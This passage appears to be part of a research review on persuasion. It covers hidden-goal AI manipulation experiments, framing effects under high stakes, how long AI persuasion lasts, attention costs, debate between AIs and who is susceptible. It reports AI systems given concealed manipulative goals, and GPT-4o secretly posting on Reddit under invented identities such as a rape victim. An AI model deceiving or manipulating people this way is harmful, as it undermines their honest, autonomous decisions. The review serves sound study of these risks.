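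Tactics may also make a hidden motive easier to notice. In the shopping conversations, 29% of people whose AI had a list of tactics mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them, compared with 13% of those whose AI had only the goal. The groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance. Most participants in both groups still described the AI as helpful.

### Why the two studies may differ

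Both studies suggest that an AI with a hidden goal gains little from a list of tactics. They differ more on the effect of the hidden goal itself. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, it increased harmful switches by about 30 percentage points on both kinds of problem. In the DeepMind study, the AI with only a hidden goal flipped beliefs more often than the cards did in finance (by 27 percentage points) and policy (by 14), but apparently less often in health.

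The different comparison groups are part of the explanation. The DeepMind study used one-sided cards, whereas Sabour and colleagues compared the manipulative AI with one that gave good advice. The gap they found therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice, and it might have been smaller if they had compared the manipulative AI with no advice.

The options differed too. Reasonable people could choose either of DeepMind's two funds or supplements, so an AI could make a fairly honest case for either. A fitness tracker that might not exist would be hard to recommend without misleading the buyer. The AI in the fitness tracker experiment was not told to be truthful, whereas DeepMind's AI was told to be truthful in the condition without manipulative tactics. Dishonesty may help most when the honest case is weak. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues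 support this, because telling GPT-4o to be truthful made it clearly less persuasive only when it argued for a conspiracy theory.

Neither study compared manipulation with fully honest argument, in which the persuader would say at the start which side it was on. The AI that DeepMind told not to deceive anyone still kept its goal from the listener. Under the hidden-influence account, that AI might count as manipulative too, at least if it exploited a weakness in how people decide.

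A later experiment suggests that concealment matters. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. Some of them saw labels that identified the tactics in the AI's replies and the hidden motives behind them. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's goal than the beliefs of people who saw no labels. This fits the argument that people can allow for an influence once they recognise it. But the labels exposed the tactics and the motives together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. If the motives did, even a speaker who used no manipulative tactics could lose much of their influence once the listener learned their motives.

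## Whether these effects hold when much is at stake

In most of the experiments on wording and persuasion, participants had little to lose. They imagined an illness, rated a policy or gave up part of a bonus worth a pound or a few dollars. Someone who is misled by a phrase in a questionnaire might read far more carefully if they could lose their home by making a mistake.

Economists have often predicted that people will think harder and make fewer mistakes when the stakes are high. Mercier expects something similar, because he thinks people check claims more closely when an error would hurt them. The opposite prediction is that high stakes lead to more mistakes, because they bring stress, uncertainty and reliance on other people. People often face a grave decision for the first time, with a deadline and few facts they can check, so they may follow a cue or defer to whoever seems to know best.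 Fraud victims and innocent suspects who confess seem to fit this prediction. Both could be true of the same person. The daughter at the hospital will probably think harder about her mother than about any questionnaire, but she still has to get most of her facts from the doctor.

A decisive experiment would be unethical, because researchers would have to randomly assign people to a very able speaker who tried to talk them into a real decision that could ruin or kill them. Researchers can only infer whether these effects hold at high stakes from trials with small stakes, a few experiments with large payments, and real cases in which nobody controlled what people heard.

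### Paying students a month's income

Researchers can more easily afford to offer very high stakes where incomes are low. For *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave reasoning problems to 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first worked on one kind of problem with no bonus, then on a second kind with a randomly assigned bonus of about $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income, and equivalent to about $2,350 in the United States after adjusting for local prices.

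The problems tested four well-known errors:

- **Base-rate neglect** means ignoring how common something is. Suppose 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and a scan flags 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. The chance that a flagged woman has cancer is 0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096), or about 7.8%. Most people give a much higher figure.
- **Anchoring** means letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Students used a digit of their phone number to generate a number near 20 or 80. They said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to reach Jupiter from the Sun, and then estimated the time.
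- **Failure of contingent reasoning** means not working out what would prove a rule false. Students saw four cards and had to check whether every card with an even number on one side was green on the other. They needed to turn over the even number and the brown card, but people often choose the green one.
- **Intuitive reasoning** means accepting the first answer that comes to mind, as people do with the bat and ball.

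Enke and colleagues posed base-rate and card problems in both an abstract version and a more familiar one, such as checking the ages of people drinking in a bar.

| Problem | Correct with small bonus | Change with large bonus (points) | Largest improvement consistent with the data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar problem | 38% | +10 | 18 |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −3 | 4 |
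| Base rates, familiar | 25% | +8 | 18 |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −5 | 3 |
| Cards, familiar | 59% | +3 | 14 |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. Anchoring also hardly changed. With either bonus, raising the irrelevant number by 10 raised the average estimate by about 5.

The students spent 39% longer on each problem when the bonus was large, but the extra effort seems to have helped only when they could see their mistake by checking. The bat and ball sum is easy to check, but someone who has never learned how to combine a base rate with a test result can spend an hour on the scan problem and get no closer to the answer. Economists and economics students asked to predict the results had expected the large bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

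This counts against the idea that large stakes are enough to make people reason well. Large stakes probably help a listener catch an error that is easy to check, but help much less against a misleading argument that only an expert could fault. However, nobody was trying to mislead these students, and they had to work alone, whereas a person with a month to decide about a pension can ask an accountant.

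The results do not clearly support the stress prediction either, because the large bonus did not reliably worsen anyone's performance. Earlier research on "choking under pressure", in which large incentives harm performance, used tasks such as throwing darts and memorising sequences. A possible bonus is also a milder pressure than the fear of losing a parent.

### The Allais paradox with large prizes

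Those problems have right answers, but many high-stakes decisions depend on how much risk a person is willing to take. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that leads many people to depart from expected utility theory, the standard theory of risky choice. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) used a version in which a computer draws one of 100 balls. With the large prizes, the options paid roughly as follows, converted to dollars.

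| Balls | First choice, safer | First choice, riskier | Second choice, safer | Second choice, riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ball | $80 | $0 | $80 | $0 |
| 10 balls | $80 | $400 | $80 | $400 |
| 89 balls | $80 | $80 | $0 | $0 |

In each choice, the 89 balls in the bottom row pay the same whichever option a person takes, so they give no reason to prefer either. The remaining 11 balls pay the same in the first choice as in the second. According to expected utility theory, anyone who takes the safer option in one choice should therefore take it in the other. If u(x) is the value a person places on x dollars, the safer option is better in both cases when

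0.11 × u(80) > 0.10 × u(400) + 0.01 × u(0)

Yet many people take the certain $80 in the first choice and gamble in the second. They seem to place a special value on certainty, which only the first choice offers. Allais thought this would happen mainly when the prizes were large compared with a person's wealth.

Gneezy and colleagues tested this with students in Kenya. For real money, 636 students made one choice each, with either the prizes above or prizes 100 times smaller. The largest prize was worth four or five months' income. Another 319 students made both choices with imaginary money. The researchers compared the share of students who took the safer option in each choice. If everyone follows the theory, the two shares should be equal.

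| Prizes | Took safer option, first choice | Took safer option, second choice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, small | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| Real, large | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Imaginary, small | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| Imaginary, large | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

With real money, the gap more than doubled when the prizes were large (p = 0.024). Gneezy and colleagues conclude that raising the stakes increased departures from the theory. But the increase depends on the measure. Hardly anyone wanted the safer option when the prizes were small, which limited how large the gap could be. As an odds ratio, the gap was about 3.2 with small prizes and 2.7 with large ones. Large stakes clearly didn't remove the pattern, but it is less certain that they strengthened the attraction of certainty.

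Large prizes also made people much more cautious. When little money was at stake, most students clearly preferred to gamble. When a month's income was at stake, they were divided, so more of them were probably close to indifferent and a guarantee could change their choice. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 value formula cannot explain this change, because it values a prize five times as large at about 4.1 times as much (5^0.88), whatever the amounts. People's sensitivity to extra money must have fallen faster than the formula allows.

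The two choices in the Allais pattern offer different prospects, so the pattern is not a framing effect. It need not be a mistake either, because a person can reasonably refuse even a 1% risk of ending up with nothing when the alternative is a guaranteed fortune. But a speaker could exploit this preference for certainty by drawing attention to whatever an option guarantees. For example, an adviser might stress that a pension fund guarantees the client's original investment without mentioning that inflation will probably reduce its value.

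Students who played for large prizes chose more like students who only imagined large prizes than like students who played for small ones. Questionnaires about imagined life-and-death decisions, such as the resuscitation survey, may therefore be more informative than their lack of consequences suggests. The answers can still be wrong in important ways. In the experiment's second choice, only 17% took the safer option when the large prizes were imaginary, compared with 32% when they were real, and a dying parent is much harder to imagine than a large prize.

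### Surgery or radiation for lung cancer

Doctors regularly describe life-and-death choices in numbers, so medicine seems a natural place to look for framing effects that matter. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 424 physicians and 491 graduate students to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery, which was riskier at first, and radiation, which had worse results after five years.

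| Out of 100 people | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Die during treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Have died by one year | 32 | 23 |
| Have died by five years | 66 | 78 |

Some participants read these death figures, and others read the equivalent numbers of survivors, such as 90 out of 100 living through surgery. All three groups found surgery more attractive when they read about survival. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% of participants overall chose surgery with the survival figures and 58% with the death figures. Physicians showed this effect despite their medical training. *Puzzle*, a short account by Statistics.com, reports that 84% of them chose surgery with the survival figures and 50% with the death figures.

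Macchi and Zulato suspected that many people misread the death figures. The 32 people who have died by one year include the 10 who died during treatment, but a reader could easily think that 32 more died after treatment. When the researchers gave the original wording to 150 Italian students, 81% chose surgery when given the survival figures and 20% when given the death figures. Some students complained that the deaths from surgery added up to 108 out of 100. The 50 medical students and 50 statistics students showed the effect too.

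The researchers then made the death figures clearer by writing that 10 people would die during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. The effect fell to about 2 points, with 73% choosing surgery when they read about survival and 71% when they read about deaths. But each group had only about 45 people, so the result is compatible with anything from a 16-point effect in the opposite direction to a 21-point effect in the usual one, a range that includes the original 17 points.

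A larger experiment with 430 people gives better evidence of the misunderstanding. Everyone read about deaths, but only 17% of those given the original figures chose surgery, compared with 69% of those given clear figures. About half of those who read the original version said the numbers were wrong.

At least part of the most famous medical framing effect may therefore come from confusing arithmetic. A patient who has time to ask what the figures mean may avoid it. But a doctor who wants a particular answer has an easy way to get it by choosing which set of figures to present, because both sets are true and a frightened patient may not add them up.

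I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) suggests that the way a risk is presented influences doctors at least as much as patients. People thought a treatment most beneficial when they read the proportion by which it reduced deaths, and least beneficial when they read survival rates. A drug that lowers the death rate from 2% to 1% cuts deaths by half, but it raises survival only from 98% to 99%. The study measured how beneficial the treatment seemed, so it does not show that doctors would prescribe differently.

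### Decisions by real patients

None of McNeil and colleagues' participants had to undergo the treatment they chose. The review *Describing treatment effects to patients* found that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures as when they read death figures. In studies with better methods or actual decisions, framing effects were still present but less convincing. This could be because real decisions reduce the influence of wording, or because weaker methods exaggerated the effect in the other studies.

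Siminoff and Fetting (1989), in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, examined how 100 patients and their doctors decided on further treatment for breast cancer. The researchers expected patients to choose more aggressive, non-standard treatment when doctors described the outcomes negatively. But the doctors' framing had no significant link to which treatment patients chose or whether they accepted the doctor's recommendation.

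This is the closest of these studies to the daughter's situation, but it's weak evidence that wording has no effect. Siminoff and Fetting observed what doctors said and did not assign the wording at random. The doctors also tended to describe outcomes the same way to every patient, however severe the disease, which left little variation to study. A persuasive phrase that every doctor used could influence every patient without producing any difference between them.

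The researchers think that spoken conversation and other, more important considerations weakened the effect of framing. A real patient can hear the same risk described several ways in one appointment and ask about side effects, and the doctor usually makes a recommendation. Any single phrase would then matter less, but the doctor would still have plenty of influence.

### Pay that workers can lose

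Employers can describe the same pay as a gain or a loss. A worker might earn $1 for each of up to 20 items, or start with $20 and lose $1 for each item short of 20. Loss aversion should make people work harder under the second contract.

A meta-analysis of 26 experiments found that describing pay as a loss raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratories (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56) but by only 0.02 in the field (−0.03 to 0.07). People may stop responding to wording once their actual work and wages are involved, but this difference is not clear evidence that they do.

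However, the laboratory results were probably too high. The smallest experiments tended to report the largest effects, which often happens when researchers publish striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. A statistical correction for this bias reduced the laboratory estimate to 0.02, the same as the field estimate. The meta-analysis team also ran a new laboratory experiment and found an effect of 0.12, which apparently came entirely from the one in five workers who preferred the loss contract.

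The difference between laboratory and field results may therefore have little to do with stakes. It gives us more reason to distrust small studies with surprising results than to believe that wording doesn't affect important decisions. The difference also concerns how hard people work, and a phrase that fails to make someone work harder could still change a close choice between two treatments.

### Close decisions and firm commitments

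The effect of wording on a decision may depend more on how evenly balanced the options seem to a person than on how much they stand to lose. The choice between surgery and radiation is extremely important but evenly balanced, because one treatment is safer in the short term and the other has better long-term results. Much less is at stake in swapping a $20 note for a $10 one, but no rewording would persuade most people to do it, because one option is clearly better.

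In the lung cancer experiment, the share of people choosing surgery fell from 75% to 58%, which divides the odds by about 2.2. Suppose a change of wording had the same effect on the odds of other choices.

| Choose an option with favourable wording | Choose it with unfavourable wording | Decisions changed per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% | 17 |
| 95% | 90% | 5 |
| 99% | 98% | 1 |

Assuming that the odds always change by the same factor is a simplification, but it illustrates how the same influence could change many close decisions and very few lopsided ones. In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2013), undergraduates advised an imaginary relative with cancer on a scale from 1 (surely radiation) to 6 (surely surgery). Their answers averaged 3.22 with survival figures and 2.68 with death figures. The wording changed how strongly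 they leaned, but both averages were on the radiation side of the 3.5 midpoint.

Values, duties and rehearsed commitments can each keep a person far from indifferent between options. Someone who values independence above a long life may find a risky operation clearly worthwhile. To change their mind, a speaker would have to change how much they value independence or convince them that the operation would not preserve it. A duty can remove an option from consideration. If the daughter believes she must keep her promise to try everything, making the alternative sound slightly better will not change her decision. A bank clerk who has practised refusing every transfer requested by phone does not need to judge each caller's story.

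To test fairly whether firmly held attitudes move less, researchers have to measure firmness before they try to persuade anyone, for instance by asking about a person's experience or interest in the subject. If they call an attitude firm because it resisted persuasion, the claim is true by definition.

*Describing treatment effects to patients* reports that wording influenced people who had little initial interest in a health behaviour, especially when it described gains. In *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making* (Woodhead, 2006), people made imaginary decisions about lung cancer. Older adults who had received or provided care, or who knew someone with cancer, were less likely to be influenced by how the options were framed. In a later study, described in the review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, survival figures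 made people more likely to choose surgery when they relied on the data in front of them instead of personal experience.

These findings fit the idea that people with their own reasons for a choice depend less on how someone else describes it. But researchers cannot randomly assign people years of experience with cancer, and people with that experience may differ from others in other ways. Experience and interest are only rough signs of a firm commitment. A man who nursed his wife through chemotherapy knows a lot about it but may be very unsure about having it himself.

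In studies of political persuasion, AI moved Americans' views of presidential candidates much less than their views on a ballot measure, perhaps because their loyalties to candidates were firmer. On British policy issues, however, people who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved further towards it than average. People can disagree without being firmly committed, since someone can rate a policy 20 out of 100 after five seconds' thought. Opponents also have more room to move.

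Under enough pressure, some innocent suspects confess, even though few people have a stronger reason to stand by what they say. But their interrogators relied on far more than wording, so these cases don't show that words alone would have been enough.

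## Whether the change lasts and occurs outside experiments

Most experiments on persuasion measure opinions minutes after a conversation that researchers paid people to have. Outside an experiment, a speaker first has to get someone's attention. If the decision comes later, the effect has to last until then, and other speakers may argue the opposite in the meantime.

### How quickly the effects fade

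In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their contest between AI and expert persuaders. Of those who had discussed UK policies, 2,782 rated the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months).

| Persuader | Shift just after the conversation (points) | Shift at follow-up (points) | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
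| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At the follow-up, about a seventh of AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points. The intervals are too wide to show that a larger share of AI's effect lasts, but there is no sign that it fades faster. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought AI's effect might fade faster because its long, rapid messages leave listeners little time to think of objections, and opinions that people form without much thought tend not to last. They had not preregistered the follow-up.

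Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 British study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. David Rand gave a higher figure, around half, in a news report carried by Vanguard. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the American election experiment.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on immigration. Americans either talked to a chatbot or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Either method raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks.

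These results suggest that most of the fading happens early. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months (0.4¹⁰), far less than the one-seventh that remained in the 2026 follow-up. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

Some effects may last longer than political ones. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cites a 2024 experiment in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still present two months later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people after a conversation meant to make them more willing to accept that they might be wrong. It found no detectable fading over two weeks, though that is a short time. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025),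 an AI tutor corrected false beliefs better than a textbook passage did, but much of this advantage had disappeared after two months.

### Deciding now or deciding later

It matters little that a persuasive effect fades if someone makes an irreversible decision during the conversation. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 bonus and let them donate again. They no longer detected any effect of the first conversation, whether with AI or a canvasser, but this did not reverse the earlier donations.

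The daughter at the hospital may be in a similar position. If the doctor's sentence persuades her to decline resuscitation for her mother tonight and her mother's heart stops tomorrow, her mother will not be resuscitated, even though the daughter might have changed her mind by the spring.

Fading matters much more when the decision comes months later. Suppose again that support averages 40 and people act once it passes 50, so 31% would act without any message. If an AI raised everyone's support by 12.9 points, 56% would act immediately. If they had to wait until only 1.9 points of the effect remained, 34% would act. A campaign that talks to voters in January may therefore gain little from those conversations in November.

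A persuader can get around this fading by asking for a decision immediately, as fraudsters often do, or by repeating the conversation. If each conversation added 13 points and 40% of the effect remained a month later, then with monthly conversations the effect would approach about 22 points (13 / 0.6) just after each one and fall to about 9 before the next.

This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first. People may respond less to arguments they have already heard, and in the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank with each question. But a listener might come to trust a speaker who has been helpful for months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

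### The cost of getting someone's attention

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Participants in experiments give their attention because researchers pay them, but a campaign has to compete for it.

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one person in the long run by dividing the cost of reaching a person by the share of people reached who would stay persuaded. They recruited people to talk to a chatbot in three ways and compared the results with unskippable YouTube video adverts.

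| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey workers | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Running the language model cost only about five cents per conversation. Almost all the rest of the money went on finding people and getting them to talk to the chatbot. If they had come to it unprompted, the cost by the same calculation would be about $1 per persuaded voter ($0.05 / 0.05).

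Of the 8,253 people who saw an advert on Meta's platforms inviting them to a conversation, only 73 took part and wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them. The survey company had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to persuade about 5,500 people.

The comparison with adverts depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that adverts keep only 1% of their survey-experiment effect in real life. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts Chen and colleagues asked, and the median was 14%. The second is that chatbots keep their full effect, even though some of the people recruited through Meta wrote only one message. If both kept 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and chatbots roughly $340 to $530. The cost comparison is good evidence that getting people's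 attention is the main expense, but it doesn't show that chatbots are cheaper than adverts.

A newer system might have a larger effect. In two experiments, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were no more persuasive than videos of people, but their chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 contest, which did best by supplying a lot of information, wrote about 1,900.

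Getting attention is also much easier for a speaker whom people already consult. The daughter listens to the doctor because she needs to know how her mother is. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, sometimes about politics. Anyone who controlled such a system could try to influence its users without paying to reach them. An outsider trying to persuade one particular judge or politician would spend little money but might never get a reply.

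### The missing effects

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) asks why AI models that are so persuasive in experiments have had so little apparent effect outside them. Any political campaign or intelligence agency can use these models, so their influence should be visible by now.

Tadepalli's main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the adverts had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats did about four points better than predicted in key races. Some campaigns also had chatbots exchange text messages with voters. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

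Covert propaganda has done no better. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models covered five, and none gained a real following. Many operations have used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The adverts are the weakest part of this evidence. AI's advantage in the experiments came from conversation, which an AI-generated video does not provide. Polls can also be wrong by four points for many reasons, so the error is weak evidence that the adverts helped.

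The text messages are more like the experiments, but no poll could detect an effect as small as theirs would be. If a campaign texted a million voters, 17,000 would reply. Even if the chatbot won over 5% of them, the campaign would gain only 850 votes, less than 0.1% of the people it contacted. A chatbot twice as persuasive would add another 850. The low reply rate supports Simon's argument about attention, but we can learn little from the election results about how a chatbot affects someone who keeps talking to it.

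Another possible reason for the lack of visible effects is that few people have tried to produce them. Only a few campaigns used chatbots to text voters in 2026, and OpenAI's first report covered much weaker models than those now available.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and tend to trust the AI by default. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion, giving more weight to the lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch guesses that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, including building relationships and spreading ideologies. An AI could be better than experts at a 14-minute argument and still be worse than them at these broader skills.

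The best counterexample is an experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post there, and according to Linch, its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The readers were unpaid and didn't know they were in an experiment, so AI can also persuade people in ordinary life once they are listening. But they had come to the forum to have their views challenged, so the experiment does not show that an AI could get the attention of people who would rather not argue.

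### When rivals also speak

Vargiu and Nai point out that voters outside experiments encounter many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them. An effect measured when only one side speaks may therefore be much larger than the effect when opposing sides speak too.

If opposing effects cancelled point for point, two equally able AI systems arguing opposite sides would leave average opinion unchanged, and an AI facing a typical human persuader from the 2026 contest would move it by about 5.6 points (12.9 − 7.3) instead of 12.9. Cancellation could also hide AI's influence in an election, since two parties that both used AI might change many individual votes without changing the result.

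Besides arguing for the opposite choice, a rival can supply facts that the first speaker left out. A second doctor could tell the daughter that resuscitation might prolong her mother's life, which the first doctor hadn't mentioned. A rival can also attack the speaker's credibility. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as politically biased.

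In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject was true. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending a different statement in three short turns. Others questioned a single AI that defended the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others. All participants then chose again.

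| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after the debates was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it is only modest evidence that people could tell who was right. The percentages imply that only about 92 people read a debate. If they had all guessed at random the second time, about 50% of their answers would be expected to be right, so about half the improvement could have happened without anyone learning anything. The result for the single AI averages conversations in which it argued for the truth with those in which it argued against the truth, so large effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

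In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who started with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a single AI argued against their initial belief. Overall, people judged the claims more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after hearing from one.

Both experiments used questions with a factual answer, and participants lost nothing by being wrong. The two debaters were also equally able. If one were much better, hearing both might help less, because the weaker debater might miss the flaw in the stronger one's false argument.

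People making a high-stakes decision may hear only one speaker. The daughter may have only one doctor to ask before she signs. In the mock theft experiment, most innocent participants gave up their right to a lawyer, who could have argued against the interrogator.

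## Who is easier to persuade, and what protects a decision

When a person hears only one speaker, the result depends partly on how easily that person is persuaded. Some people change their views more than others, but education, intelligence and age predict this less well than one might expect, and studies disagree about their effects.

### Knowledge and firm opinions

Knowing the subject seems to help people resist persuasion. In the 2026 contest, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among listeners who already knew more about the issue. Knowing how AI models work may help too, as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people with this knowledge are less susceptible to them.

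People with firm opinions also seem harder to persuade, but this effect is hard to separate from that of knowing more about the subject. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that support rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics in the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelic drugs, a subject voters had heard far less about than Trump.

The evidence on general thinking ability conflicts. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* found that older adults with lower cognitive ability were more likely to have lost money to fraud. But *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that people who enjoy effortful thinking reported changing their minds more. In that study, 770 Italians had four weekly conversations with an AI about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety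 about mathematics. People who trusted AI more, or were more agreeable or extraverted, also reported more change.

The paper's title overstates the result. Carrillo and colleagues asked people how much the conversation had changed their views, and people who enjoy thinking may just be more likely to notice or admit a change. The result would also make sense if these people follow arguments more closely, as the information view implies.

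### Age and loneliness

*Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) concludes that research has reached no consensus on whether older people are easier to deceive. It describes a review of 21 articles that found no consistent evidence that older adults fall for online fraud more often. In a study of COVID-19 scams, older people were as willing to respond as younger ones, although they saw the offers as riskier. More educated people and previous victims were more vulnerable, so education and past experience of fraud do not guarantee protection.

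*The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* suggests that age could indirectly affect how much people give to liars. Older adults were more inclined to believe emotional pleas, and people with this inclination donated more to murderers who were lying. But older and younger participants donated similar amounts, and age had no direct link to being defrauded.

Loneliness has a clearer link to fraud. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 823 people aged 60 or over in American households known to have sent money to mail fraudsters. The table shows how several factors related to the number of frauds people reported in the past year, after adjusting for the others.

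| Factor | Difference in number of frauds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One point lonelier on a three-point scale | +46% | 28% to 67% |
| Could not easily find $2,000 in an emergency | +30% | 5% to 61% |
| Aged 80 or over, compared with 60s | +6% | −17% to 35% |
| No education beyond high school | +4% | −13% to 25% |
| Lives with others | +2% | −18% to 26% |

The estimate implies that people at the top of the loneliness scale, which runs from 1 to 3, experience about twice as many frauds as people at the bottom (1.46² ≈ 2.1). Fraudsters may appeal to lonely people by offering company, but fraud could also make its victims lonelier. Because everyone surveyed came from a household that had already responded to a scam, the survey is better evidence about repeated fraud than about who falls for a first one.

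### Fatigue, stress and time pressure

Losing sleep can make a person more susceptible to influence. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* describes preliminary experiments in which sleep-deprived people were five times as likely as rested people to sign a false confession. Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, found that young adults who had missed a night's sleep were more likely to include misleading information in their later account of an event. A week of five-hour nights had a similar effect on adolescents.

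These results are some evidence against Mercier's expectation that tired people stick to what they already believe. But a false memory doesn't have to contradict a firm belief, and an exhausted suspect may sign a confession only to end the questioning.

Stress and deadlines may matter in the same way. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) found that American fraud victims reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for other people. The victims had also faced 58% more fraud attempts, so greater exposure may explain part of their extra risk. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* cites experiments in which a time limit made students more likely to respond to a fraudulent message.

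### Why no known trait makes a person immune

Even many traits together leave most of the differences between people unexplained. The factors DeLiema and colleagues measured together explained 23% of the variation in how often people were victims. Carrillo and colleagues' model, which included personality, background and behaviour in the conversations, explained 34% of the variation in self-reported change.

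A trait can also protect someone against one kind of influence and leave them open to another. A person who enjoys thinking may ignore an adviser's job title but be persuaded by a long, false argument. Expertise doesn't protect against every kind of influence either. Physicians' choices between lung cancer treatments shifted much as patients' did when the same outcomes were presented as survival rates rather than death rates.

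*Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Haghighi and Wong, 2026) describes susceptibility as the joint result of factors such as prior knowledge, emotion, group loyalty and time pressure, rather than a fixed trait. If so, a careful person can still be easy to persuade in some circumstances. The daughter at the hospital may be sceptical by temperament, but she is also frightened, short of sleep and new to the subject.

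### Arguing back

People who argue with a speaker have to think of reasons for their own opinion, which strengthens it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments suggesting that people do less of this when they believe they are talking to an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought their partner was a person and others thought it was an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more.

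Tomaino attributes the AI's advantage to people seeing little point in arguing with something they think they cannot persuade. Many participants in pilot studies thought an AI had no real opinions or had a fixed position. In later experiments, Tomaino told some participants that the AI was open to persuasion and gave others the explicit goal of persuading their partner. Both changes made people argue more and reduced the AI's advantage. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they could not answer.

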